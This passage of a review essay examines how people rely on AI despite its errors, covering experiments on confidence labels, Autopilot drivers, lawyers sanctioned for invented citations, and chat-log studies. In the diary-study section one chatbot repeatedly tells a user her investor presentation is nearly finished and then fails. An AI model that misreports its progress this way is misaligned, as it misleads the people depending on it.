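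| Failures in ten attempts | Bid that the record alone would justify | Average bid |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45 cents | 27 cents |
| 3 | 35 cents | 24 cents |
| 5 | 25 cents | 21 cents |

The low bids may reflect underreliance, a dislike of the gamble, or participants' doubts about their own prompts. The change from row to row is more informative. Bids fell by 6 cents between one failure and five, although the record justified a fall of 20. Even if participants expected to spoil four prompts in ten, which would explain the average bid of 27 cents, bids should have fallen by 12 cents. Participants in this experiment did react to errors, but probably less than they should have.

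Anthis and colleagues expected failures on simple diagrams to put people off more than failures on complicated ones, because Dreyfuss and Raux had found that people lose more confidence in an AI that fails an easy problem. The average bids hardly differed (23 and 25 cents, a difference that could be chance). Failures on simple diagrams did more to lower participants' ratings of what they could achieve with AI, so this is another case where an attitude changed without a clear change in behaviour.

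People's trust also depends on features of an error that are weak evidence of the system's accuracy. In *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025) had 364 people watch an AI classify 14 images, either as a military security check or to protect children on social media. For most participants, the AI wrongly flagged one harmless image as dangerous. The researchers varied whether this mistake was serious or minor and whether it came first, last or at a random point.

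In Freel and colleagues' experiment, trust was lowest when a serious mistake came last, at 2.72 out of 5, compared with 3.35 when a minor mistake came last. The AI classified 13 of 14 images correctly in both cases. A serious mistake is a good reason to be careful because it does more harm, but its coming last is a good reason only if the system might be getting worse. Some participants who saw the mistake first wrote that the later successes had led them to trust the AI. The combined effect of timing and severity was clear only in the military setting, and it weakened when the researchers excluded people who had seen no mistake (p = 0.08). They measured only trust, so we don't know whether participants would have rejected more correct classifications.

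The finding is still a reason to be suspicious of demonstrations. Freel and colleagues raise the possibility that a company could gain more trust from viewers by ending a demonstration with a run of successes than by showing the same results in another order.

### Whether one error spreads to other systems

A user who sees an error also has to decide whether it is evidence about that kind of answer, that chatbot or AI in general. In the 13 studies reported in *Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023), 3,724 participants learned of a failure by an AI system or a person in a government service, such as the allocation of disability benefits. Participants generalized more readily from one AI system's failure to another AI system than from one person's failure to another person. The researchers attribute this to a tendency to see AI systems as much alike but people as individuals.

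Dai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Once One Fails, All Are Suspect*, report the same difference in four further experiments but explain it differently. Their participants seemed to think that AI is inflexible and cannot learn from its mistakes. *The AI Double Standard* (2024) extends the idea from errors to moral wrongs. When one AI system acts immorally, people judge other AI systems by its conduct too.

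In the spacecraft experiments, by contrast, students did not even transfer their suspicion from one function of a device to another function of the same device. The results probably differ because the participants had different information. Bahner and colleagues' students had practised for hours, could inspect the readings themselves and knew that alarms and diagnoses were separate functions. Someone who reads that an algorithm wrongly cut disability benefits in Arkansas knows nothing about how it works, so she can only categorise it as "AI". The studies also differed in that Bahner and colleagues measured behaviour, namely the students' checking, while Longoni and colleagues measured judgements and willingness to apply for public services, not whether people followed an AI's answer.

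Generalising from one AI to another is sometimes reasonable. Longoni and colleagues point out that government systems come from different makers and are unlikely to resemble each other. Chatbots are more alike. Topaz and colleagues asked 26 language models for biomedical references and found the whole group unreliable, so someone who has caught one chatbot inventing a reference is right to suspect the references of the next. They would be wrong to infer that the second chatbot can't convert miles to kilometres. A warning that chatbots invent references is therefore more useful than a warning that AI makes mistakes, because it specifies the task.

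### Showing how sure the system is

A designer can also change the answers users see rather than their experience with the system. Steyvers and colleagues found that language models' probabilities contain information about which answers are wrong that readers cannot get from the explanations. One obvious remedy is to show readers this information.

Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026), in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, tested how displaying an AI's confidence affects users when the display is accurate and when it is not. In Italy, 184 people solved 20 five-option logic puzzles. They answered each puzzle alone, then saw the advice of a simulated AI that was "highly", "moderately" or "slightly" confident, and could change their answer. The AI was right on 50% of the puzzles, while people working alone in a pilot study were right on about 26%.

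On eight puzzles, the label matched the advice, with the AI labeled highly confident when it was right and slightly confident when it was wrong. On seven, the labels were reversed, and the remaining five had the middle label. Accuracy rose by 20 percentage points between the first answer and the second when the label matched, but by only 2 points when it was reversed.

Fregosi and colleagues measured overreliance and underreliance separately. For overreliance, they took people who first answered correctly and then saw wrong advice, and divided the number who gave up their answer by the number who kept it. For underreliance, they took people who first answered wrongly and then saw correct advice, and divided the number who kept their answer by the number who switched. In both cases, a value below 1 means that more people made the right choice than the wrong one.

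| Confidence label | Overreliance | Underreliance |
|---|---|---|
| Matched the advice | 0.14 | 0.54 |
| Wrong way round | 0.46 | 6.29 |
| Moderately confident | 0.07 | 1.44 |

A misleading confidence label increased both overreliance and underreliance, but it increased underreliance more. Most people who already had the right answer kept it even when wrong advice was labeled high confidence, while the great majority of people with a wrong answer ignored right advice labeled low confidence.

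Participants followed confident advice and ignored hesitant advice, but they had not become better at judging logic puzzles, so this worked only when the labels were good. The label was a good guide for only 8 of the 15 puzzles with a high or low label, barely better than chance. Yet participants rated confident advice as more useful than hesitant advice (2.48 against 1.87 on a scale from 1 to 4). Their ratings differed much less between matched and mismatched labels (2.21 against 2.09). A company that chose its labels by customer ratings would therefore be tempted to make its chatbot sound confident.

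The size of these effects may not carry over to a real product. Everyone saw the same puzzles in the same order, so the puzzles with misleading labels may also have been harder. The experiment had no group without labels. "Matched" also meant a perfect match, whereas a real system that says it is highly confident will still be wrong some of the time.

Even a good confidence label helps a user more if she can check the answers. Suppose a chatbot gives 100 answers, 80 of them right. It marks 75 as highly confident, of which 72 are right, and 25 as doubtful, of which 8 are right. A user who follows the confident answers and replaces all the doubtful ones loses the 8 right answers and corrects, say, half of the 17 wrong ones. She ends with 80.5 right answers on average, compared with 80 if she had followed every answer. If she instead looks up only the 25 doubtful answers, keeps the 8 that are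 right and corrects half of the others, she ends with 88.5.

### Whether better reliance needs a change in beliefs about oneself

None of these experiments asked people how likely they were to be misled compared with others. Reichenbach and colleagues asked how trustworthy the aid was, and Jones and colleagues asked how often the advisor had been wrong. Fregosi and colleagues came closest to measuring beliefs about oneself by asking participants how confident they were in each answer, but they didn't ask participants how often they expected to fall for bad advice.

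Reliance nevertheless improved in several of these experiments. The spacecraft students who had already seen the aid fail caught more of its later failures, and the puzzle solvers did better with accurate labels. Both groups could have improved without becoming more modest about themselves. A student can learn that an aid misses faults and watch it more closely, yet still believe that she is more alert than her classmates. Personal experience may well also change how people see their own risk, as it did in the Belgian survey on COVID-19, but we cannot tell from these experiments whether that happened or contributed to the improvement.

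In the study by Jones and colleagues, participants rated their own expertise in physics, logic and probability. Those who rated themselves higher answered more questions correctly when working alone, so their self-ratings had some basis, but they were no harder for the assistant to persuade. A user who correctly believes she knows more than most people could therefore still be wrong to infer that a chatbot's errors will mislead her less often.

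### Sources, pauses and help that adapts to trust

Confidence labels require a system that can estimate when it is likely to be wrong. Other designs give users something to check or make them think before they accept an answer.

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues tested the first approach in a 2025 experiment in which 308 people answered factual questions with a language model's help. Adding an explanation made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, which reduced underreliance but increased overreliance. People relied less on wrong answers when the model gave sources or when its explanation contained an inconsistency. Readers can find an inconsistency without leaving the page, but a source helps them catch an error only if it exists and they open it, and in a literature review the model may have invented the source.

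In an earlier study from 2021, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos compared ordinary AI explanations with designs that forced people to think by making them decide before seeing the AI's suggestion, wait for it or ask for it. These designs reduced overreliance, but participants gave the worst ratings to the ones that reduced it most, and people who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more than others. Bo and colleagues took a similar approach in the version of their advice that left out the conclusion.

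The newer experiments suggest that deciding before seeing the AI's advice is, by itself, weak protection against its errors. Participants in the studies by Jones and colleagues and by Fregosi and colleagues all committed to an answer first, yet in Jones and colleagues' third experiment, many still abandoned a correct answer they had been 95% confident in. Neither study had a comparison group that saw the advice immediately, so results might have been worse without the first answer. People who enjoy effortful thinking were again somewhat harder to mislead. The users who most need a pause may benefit least from it if it mainly helps people who would have stopped to think anyway.

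Help that adapts to the user is meant to correct both too little trust and too much. In a 2025 study by Srinivasan and Thomason, people who trusted an AI too little saw arguments in favour of its answer, and people who trusted it a great deal saw arguments against. This reduced inappropriate reliance by up to 38% in tests with laypeople answering science questions and doctors making diagnoses. That figure combines following wrong advice with rejecting right advice, so it does not show how much each kind of mistake fell.

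The approach depends on trust predicting what the user will do, which it may not. After an early failure, the spacecraft students' trust slowly returned, but they kept checking nearly everything. A system that adapted to their ratings would have begun giving them counter-arguments to its own diagnoses despite this checking. It would have done so even when the diagnosis was right, because high trust shows only that the user is inclined to agree. To give counter-arguments when they would help, the system would need some estimate of how likely it is to be wrong, as a confidence label does.

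## Records of AI use in driving, law and everyday chat

Most participants in the experiments on warnings, lessons and feedback had little to lose by following a wrong answer. Drivers and lawyers can lose much more, and records of their behavior show whether people check AI carefully when mistakes have serious consequences. But these records rarely show what people believed about their own risk, and almost never show what they believed about other people's. Many also include only failures, not the times when somebody checked and nothing went wrong.

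### Drivers of partly automated cars

A car with partial automation steers, brakes and keeps its speed, but the driver must watch the road and be ready to take over. In 2022, Nordhoff and Hagenzieker (2024), in *I will raise my hand and say ‘I over-trust Autopilot’*, interviewed 103 Tesla users about two such systems, Autopilot and the more advanced Full Self-Driving Beta. Participants had been using Autopilot for 27 months on average.

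Of these drivers, 79% said that Autopilot does not make driving autonomous, and 90% said that drivers should keep their hands on the wheel. Yet some described taking their eyes off the road or their hands off the wheel. The driver quoted in the title admitted to using Autopilot "too liberally", and another had written an entire email while driving. Nordhoff and Hagenzieker conclude that understanding a system's limits does not guarantee that people use it properly.

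Participants may have understood those limits less well than this suggests, because 75% also agreed that there were "no safety issues with Autopilot". The question was confusingly worded, and one driver quoted about it said that the car needed babysitting. But if most people meant what they answered, they may have overestimated how safe Autopilot was for everyone. That could explain their inattention even if they didn't think they were at less risk than other drivers.

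A few remarks come closer to personal beliefs about risk. One driver said that Autopilot's mistakes on the highway were slow enough for a person to grab the wheel in time, and that they put their hands on it there only "to appease the system". Another felt safe because they could take over at any time. Both were confident that a driver could catch the errors. The interviewers asked participants how their driving compared with other people's, but not whether they were less likely than others to miss one of Autopilot's mistakes, so the study cannot show a self-other gap for these errors. Participants came mainly from online groups and 91% were men, so the percentages may not apply to other drivers.

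Nordhoff, Stapel and colleagues (2023), in *Do driver's characteristics, system performance, perceived safety, and trust influence how drivers*, surveyed 628 users of partly automated cars. Those who trusted the system more were more likely to do other things at the wheel, but the correlation was only 0.18, so trust accounted for about 3% of the variation in this behaviour. The link was stronger in a statistical model of the answers (0.31), but the results table for a larger version of the model lists two values for it, 0.309 and −0.044. The simple correlation is therefore a safer guide. Drivers may do other things because they trust the system, or they may come to trust it after looking away many times without an accident.

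Only 22% of these drivers said they would switch the system off when they noticed they were getting sleepy, which Nordhoff and colleagues consider a serious safety concern. But the question did not ask whether they would stop the car, and a sleepy driver who switches off the assistance and keeps driving may be in more danger than before.

American evidence also links partial automation with distraction. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation funded by insurers, surveyed regular users of systems from General Motors, Nissan and Tesla. These drivers said they were more likely to do things like eat or text with the system on than when driving unassisted, according to CBT News' *Many drivers using partially automated vehicles treat them as fully self-driving*. A four-week trial that observed drivers, *Behavior change associated with using partial automation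 among three samples of drivers*, found that they paid less attention to the road with partial automation than without it. IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* reports that in one of the three groups, drivers using Volvo's system were distracted more than 30% of the time.

Some of this difference may come from the roads, because drivers can choose to use the system where driving is easy and a glance away is less dangerous. The systems have also changed. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety says earlier research mostly used the first versions, sometimes with drivers who were new to the car. It is working with the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute to compare how drivers behave when newer systems are active and when they are available but switched off.

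### Whether attention reminders work

Many partly automated cars remind drivers to pay attention. In a second study that IIHS describes, 14 people who had never used partial automation drove a 2020 Tesla Model 3 for a month. Malay Mail (2024) reports that they covered over 19,300 km with Autopilot on and received 3,858 attention warnings, roughly one every 5 km. They responded in about three seconds on average, usually by nudging the steering wheel, which mostly kept the warning from escalating.

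The reminders clearly changed what drivers did with their hands. But drivers can nudge the wheel while reading a message, so a quick response is weak evidence that the driver looked at the road.

Drivers' opinions of the reminders are not much better evidence. The vast majority of surveyed American owners who had received reminders found them helpful and said they felt safer using the system, according to IIHS's *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving*. But feeling safe can make drivers less attentive. One driver whom Nordhoff and Hagenzieker interviewed felt "safe enough to become complacent", and another looked out of the side window at the scenery because feeling safe made them more relaxed.

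A camera that tracks the driver's eyes measures something closer to attention. The driver who wrote the email did so in a Tesla whose camera was not monitoring them, and said they could not do the same in their other Tesla, where the camera was. This is one person's account, but it suggests that monitoring can change behaviour even if the driver's beliefs stay the same.

Steering design may also affect drivers' willingness to intervene. IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* (2024) reports that drivers used to systems that switch off when they try to steer were less willing to steer or put their hands on the wheel in difficult situations than drivers whose systems let them share the steering. People choose their own cars, however, so the two groups may have differed from the start.

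### Invented citations in court

In June 2023 a federal court in New York fined two lawyers $5,000 in *Mata v. Avianca* for submitting court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. The story spread quickly, and the software developer Simon Willison wrote at the time that it would hopefully "inoculate a lot of lawyers" against similar mistakes. In *AI Hallucination Cases*, Willison (2025) called this assumption naive.

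He was commenting on a database kept by Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher whom the ABA Journal profiled (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). The database had 149 cases in June 2025 and 690 that December (eDiscovery Today, 2025, *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot*). By 12 October 2026 it had 2,184, including 1,492 in the United States, according to Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data. In the United Kingdom, the barrister Matthew Lee keeps a separate list, which reached 100 suspected or confirmed cases that month (Lee, 2026, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*).

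Vaquill also counted the American cases that involved a lawyer.

| Year | American cases involving a lawyer |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 4 |
| 2024 | 14 |
| 2025 | 207 |
| 2026, to 12 October | 361 |

Most of these lawyers filed their papers after *Mata* had made the problem famous. In *Cassata v Michael Macrina Architect, P.C*, a New York lawsuit over a collapsed house, the defendant's lawyer cited two cases that do not exist, an invented quotation, and two real cases that did not support her argument. The judge, Kevins (2026), found that she had also copied parts of another lawyer's brief from an unrelated case, in which the judge had already criticised that brief for citing non-existent decisions.

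The lawyer admitted all this but denied using AI for her research. She said she had found the brief on Westlaw, a legal database, and copied from it without checking. Kevins did not believe the denial and thought it more likely that the lawyer had used AI, received "a very convincing and well-written legal argument" and not taken the time to verify it.

The lawyer probably knew in general that AI invents cases. Her firm's handbook had rules on using AI, and Kevins wrote that since *Mata* "presumably the bench and bar have been forewarned". But we can't tell from the ruling what she thought about these particular citations. She may have believed they were sound, or not thought about them at all. If her own account is true, she trusted another lawyer's brief, and her beliefs about AI errors had little to do with what happened.

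An Illinois case provides clearer evidence that a lawyer knew of the danger. In December 2025, a court there fined a law firm $50,000 and one of its lawyers $10,000 over false citations, according to the law firm Klemchuk's *Sanctions for Misuse of AI in Court Submissions Increasing Sharply*. The lawyer who drafted the document had published an article about the dangers of using AI without verification. Klemchuk adds that another court had sanctioned her over at least 12 invalid citations from her use of AI. She evidently believed in general that AI makes things up, and even taught this to others, but her own filing still contained false citations.

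Being caught does not always make users more careful either. In *Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue*, opposing counsel found 13 fake citations and eight real cases with fictitious quotations in a lawyer's brief. The New York State Bar Association's *Beyond the Mirage* reports that the court ordered him to explain why it should not punish him, and that his reply and a later brief both contained new false citations. In February 2026 the judge imposed sanctions that ended the case because he had failed to "learn from his mistakes", according to National Law Review's *Court Sanctions Highlight Potential Risks of Using Unchecked AI in Litigation* (2026). In the spacecraft experiments, most students who had once seen a wrong diagnosis checked the later ones carefully. This lawyer kept submitting false citations even though he had much more at stake and knew which kind of error to look for.

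### Why these cases do not prove optimism

Lawyers have continued to file invented citations after wide publicity about such cases. We would expect this if lawyers think the problem mainly affects others, but it could also have several other causes.

The rise in cases doesn't show that lawyers have become less careful, because nobody knows how many filings used AI and were correct. If lawyers file 10,000 AI-assisted documents in one year and courts notice an invented citation in 2% of them, there will be 200 cases. If they file 200,000 two years later and the share falls to 0.4%, there will be 800, even though the risk per document has fallen by four-fifths. Social Science Space's *A status check on hallucinated case law incidents* (2026) makes the related point that the 719 cases then in the database could be "a drop in the ocean" of American litigation.

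The database also misses errors that no court noticed. Charlotin explains in *AI Hallucination Cases* that it includes only decisions in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on invented material. Courts and opposing lawyers may now be better at finding fake citations, but eDiscovery Today doubts that this explains the increase, because better detection should also have revealed more cases from 2023 and 2024. However, few people have a reason to check a lawsuit's citations once it is over, so better detection may not reveal many older errors.

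Even a complete count would provide little evidence of what lawyers believed. Suppose 90% of all lawyers think they are less likely than their colleagues to be fooled by AI, and this belief has no effect on whether they check its output. About 90% of the lawyers in the database would still hold that belief. To show that optimism contributes to false citations, a researcher would need to compare the lawyers in the database with lawyers who used AI and did not file false citations.

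There are also simpler explanations for many of the cases:

- **Ignorance.** In 885 of the 1,492 American cases that Vaquill counted, the people who filed the false material were representing themselves. Many of them may never have heard of *Mata*.
- **Pressure.** One lawyer who failed to check ChatGPT's citations said that his mother and aunt had been in hospital at the time and died soon afterwards, as Law360's *4 Attys Sanctioned Over AI Hallucinations In Legal Brief* reports. In a Delaware case, a lawyer said that he had received the filing at the last minute, according to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*.
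- **General neglect.** In November 2026, Ohio's Supreme Court indefinitely suspended a lawyer who had been dishonest about citing four invented cases. She also owed more than $647,000 in judgments for neglecting clients' cases and other misconduct, according to Court News Ohio's *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations* (2026). A lawyer who neglects her work in general may skip checks whatever she thinks of AI.

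A lawyer might even skip the checks after judging her risk correctly. Vaquill found a median payment of $3,000 among the American cases involving a lawyer and a payment. Assume that checking 20 citations takes an hour worth $300 to her, and that a $3,000 fine is the only penalty. She then saves money by not checking if her chance of being caught is below one in ten. This calculation leaves out the harm to her client, the court and her reputation, and the risk that she is suspended or pays far more. A lawyer who ignored these risks would be selfish or short-sighted, but not necessarily optimistic about how many false citations she misses.

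The court in *Mata* based its finding of bad faith partly on "acts of conscious avoidance". Lawyers normally use this term for people who suspect the truth and avoid confirming it, not for people who sincerely believe their citations are safe.

### What users say to chatbots after an answer

Unlike court records, which contain only failures, chat logs also contain ordinary exchanges. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) studied what people wrote immediately after a chatbot's answer. They used one collection of publicly shared conversations with four chatbots and another of ChatGPT conversations that users had agreed to contribute.

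They found 368,644 exchanges in which a user replied to a claim or recommendation that could be checked. A language model sorted the replies into three groups:

- **Checking** means asking for evidence, an explanation or confirmation, for example "Are you sure?"
- **Challenging** means disputing the answer or offering a correction.
- **Accepting** means carrying on without any visible check or challenge.

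Users checked or challenged the answer in 28.7% of these exchanges. The share was 30.3% in the publicly shared conversations and 25.2% in the others.

Users did not necessarily trust the other 71% of answers. If the student asks for a reference, looks it up in a library catalogue and then asks the chatbot to format it, her reply counts as accepting the answer, because the logs do not record what she did outside the chat. If she closes the window after getting the reference, the exchange is not in the data, because Biswas and Lin included only answers to which the user replied.

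The model also mislabelled some replies. One person reviewed 200 replies it had labelled as checking and 200 it had labelled as challenging, and agreed with 89% of the checking labels and 92% of the challenging labels. If all the mislabelled replies were really cases of accepting, the share of replies that checked or challenged would fall from 28.7% to about 26%. But nobody measured how many checks and challenges the model had missed, so the true share could also be higher than 28.7%.

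The logs also don't show whether users questioned the answers that were wrong. Biswas and Lin did not test whether the chatbots' claims were true, so a user who challenged a correct answer and accepted a false one would look as careful as one who did the reverse. A user who asks "Are you sure?" is also asking the same system that may have made the mistake. Users often had little else to rely on. Of the answers in these exchanges, 31.9% used language that appealed to sources such as research, reports or experts, but only 1.33% contained a written web address.

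The checks and challenges were concentrated in some conversations, so the average does not mean that a typical user questions two or three answers in ten. Some people may question almost everything and others almost nothing, or the same person may check tax answers more carefully than recipes.

### What users say about the errors they have noticed

Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025) surveyed 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, for *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*. Of these, 187 used language models. Among the users, 82% knew that the models could invent things and 68% had noticed it happening to them. Asked how it had affected their trust, 49% reported no change, 20% a small loss and 31% a large one.

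Some users whose trust did not change had been sceptical from the beginning, so unchanged trust is not necessarily a sign of complacency. Some of those who lost a lot of trust first learned of the problem from an example in the survey. One wrote that every answer AI had ever given them now made them feel insecure.

About 11% said they adjusted their trust to what was at stake. One user trusted the information completely "if it's ok to be wrong", but only 70–80% when it had to be correct. Higher stakes do not make an answer less likely to be true, so this user may have been describing how willing they were to act on it. That caution makes sense, but Ryser and colleagues had no record of how often the answers were right or whether users checked the important ones. Their title therefore claims more than they could measure when it calls this trust "calibrated".

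Another 18% said that they had never experienced an invented answer, and 14% were unsure. One of the unsure users wrote, "I haven't noticed them, but I can't rule out being affected", which is almost exactly the personal belief that the student lacks. Another used the model only to shorten or rearrange their own texts, which may carry less risk than asking for facts. A questionnaire that compared these users' ratings of their own risk with the average could class both as optimists, although each had thought sensibly about their situation.

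### When carrying on after an error is reasonable

In *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*, Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026) followed 51 daily chatbot users in the United States, Germany and Singapore through diaries, interviews and visits. Even serious errors did not significantly change how people used chatbots if they felt that AI had made them more capable.

One participant, whom the researchers call Rhonda, asked a chatbot to prepare a presentation for investors. It repeatedly told her the work was nearly finished, then failed ten hours before the meeting, and she had to make the presentation herself. She kept using it because she felt it had helped her in much more important ways, including in leaving a religious cult. Sal, a medical student, asked for investment advice and noticed only late in a long exchange that the chatbot had invented a key figure.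 He laughed off the error, saying that the chatbot "isn't supposed to be reliable" and that he had never trusted it.

Both users knew that the chatbot had failed them and didn't think that errors only happened to other people, but they still thought it was worth using. Whether they were right depends on both the decision to keep using the chatbot and the separate decision whether to check its answers.

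Suppose a chatbot saves a user 10 minutes per answer, but one answer in 20 is wrong, and she loses an hour each time she misses an error. If she misses every error, she loses an average of 3 minutes per answer and still gains 7 overall, so she should keep using the chatbot. If a 2-minute check would expose every error in time to avoid the loss, she would gain 8 minutes per answer by checking every answer, so she should also start checking. If she lost only 20 minutes to each missed error, she would gain 9 minutes per answer without checks and 8 with them, so she would be right not to check.

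Optimism about herself could lead her to the wrong decision. If she believes that she notices nine errors in ten at a glance, when she actually notices none, she will think that errors that each lose her an hour reduce the value of an average answer by only 0.3 minutes, so checking will seem like a waste of time. To an observer, she would look the same as the user who is right not to check, because both keep using the chatbot without checking. To tell them apart, the observer would need to know how many errors each of them misses, how many they think they miss, and how much time those errors lose them.

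On this reasoning, Rhonda's decision to continue seems easier to defend than Sal's lack of caution. She could hardly have overlooked a missing presentation, so she learned not to depend on the chatbot for urgent work, but not that it could fool her. Sal had learned that a false figure could get past him on a subject where mistakes cost money. His low opinion of the chatbot's reliability is sound as a general belief, but he says the error did not make him more careful.

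Charlotin has seen more invented citations than almost anyone and still uses AI in his own work. He told Ochsner, in *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*, that he has to work around its inventions but the gain in efficiency is worth the inconvenience. Continued use is hardly evidence of unrealistic optimism in someone who knows the errors well and plans for them.

The gains need as much scrutiny as the errors. Yu and colleagues found that people expected AI to save them far more time than it did, and Beacock and colleagues warn that feeling more capable may not bring lasting benefits. Beacock's team also studied daily users, which excludes anyone who gave up chatbots after a bad error and so favours people who think the gains are worth the errors. Several of the team worked for Google, which sells a chatbot, though they report participants' doubts about AI as well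 as their enthusiasm.

A trade can also be good for the user and bad for other people. IIHS found little evidence that partial automation prevents crashes beyond those already prevented by features such as automatic emergency braking, and its president compared it to conveniences such as power windows and heated seats. The driver who wrote an email at the wheel saved some time, but other people on the road shared the risk and got nothing in return. That would be a bad trade even if the driver had judged their own risk correctly.
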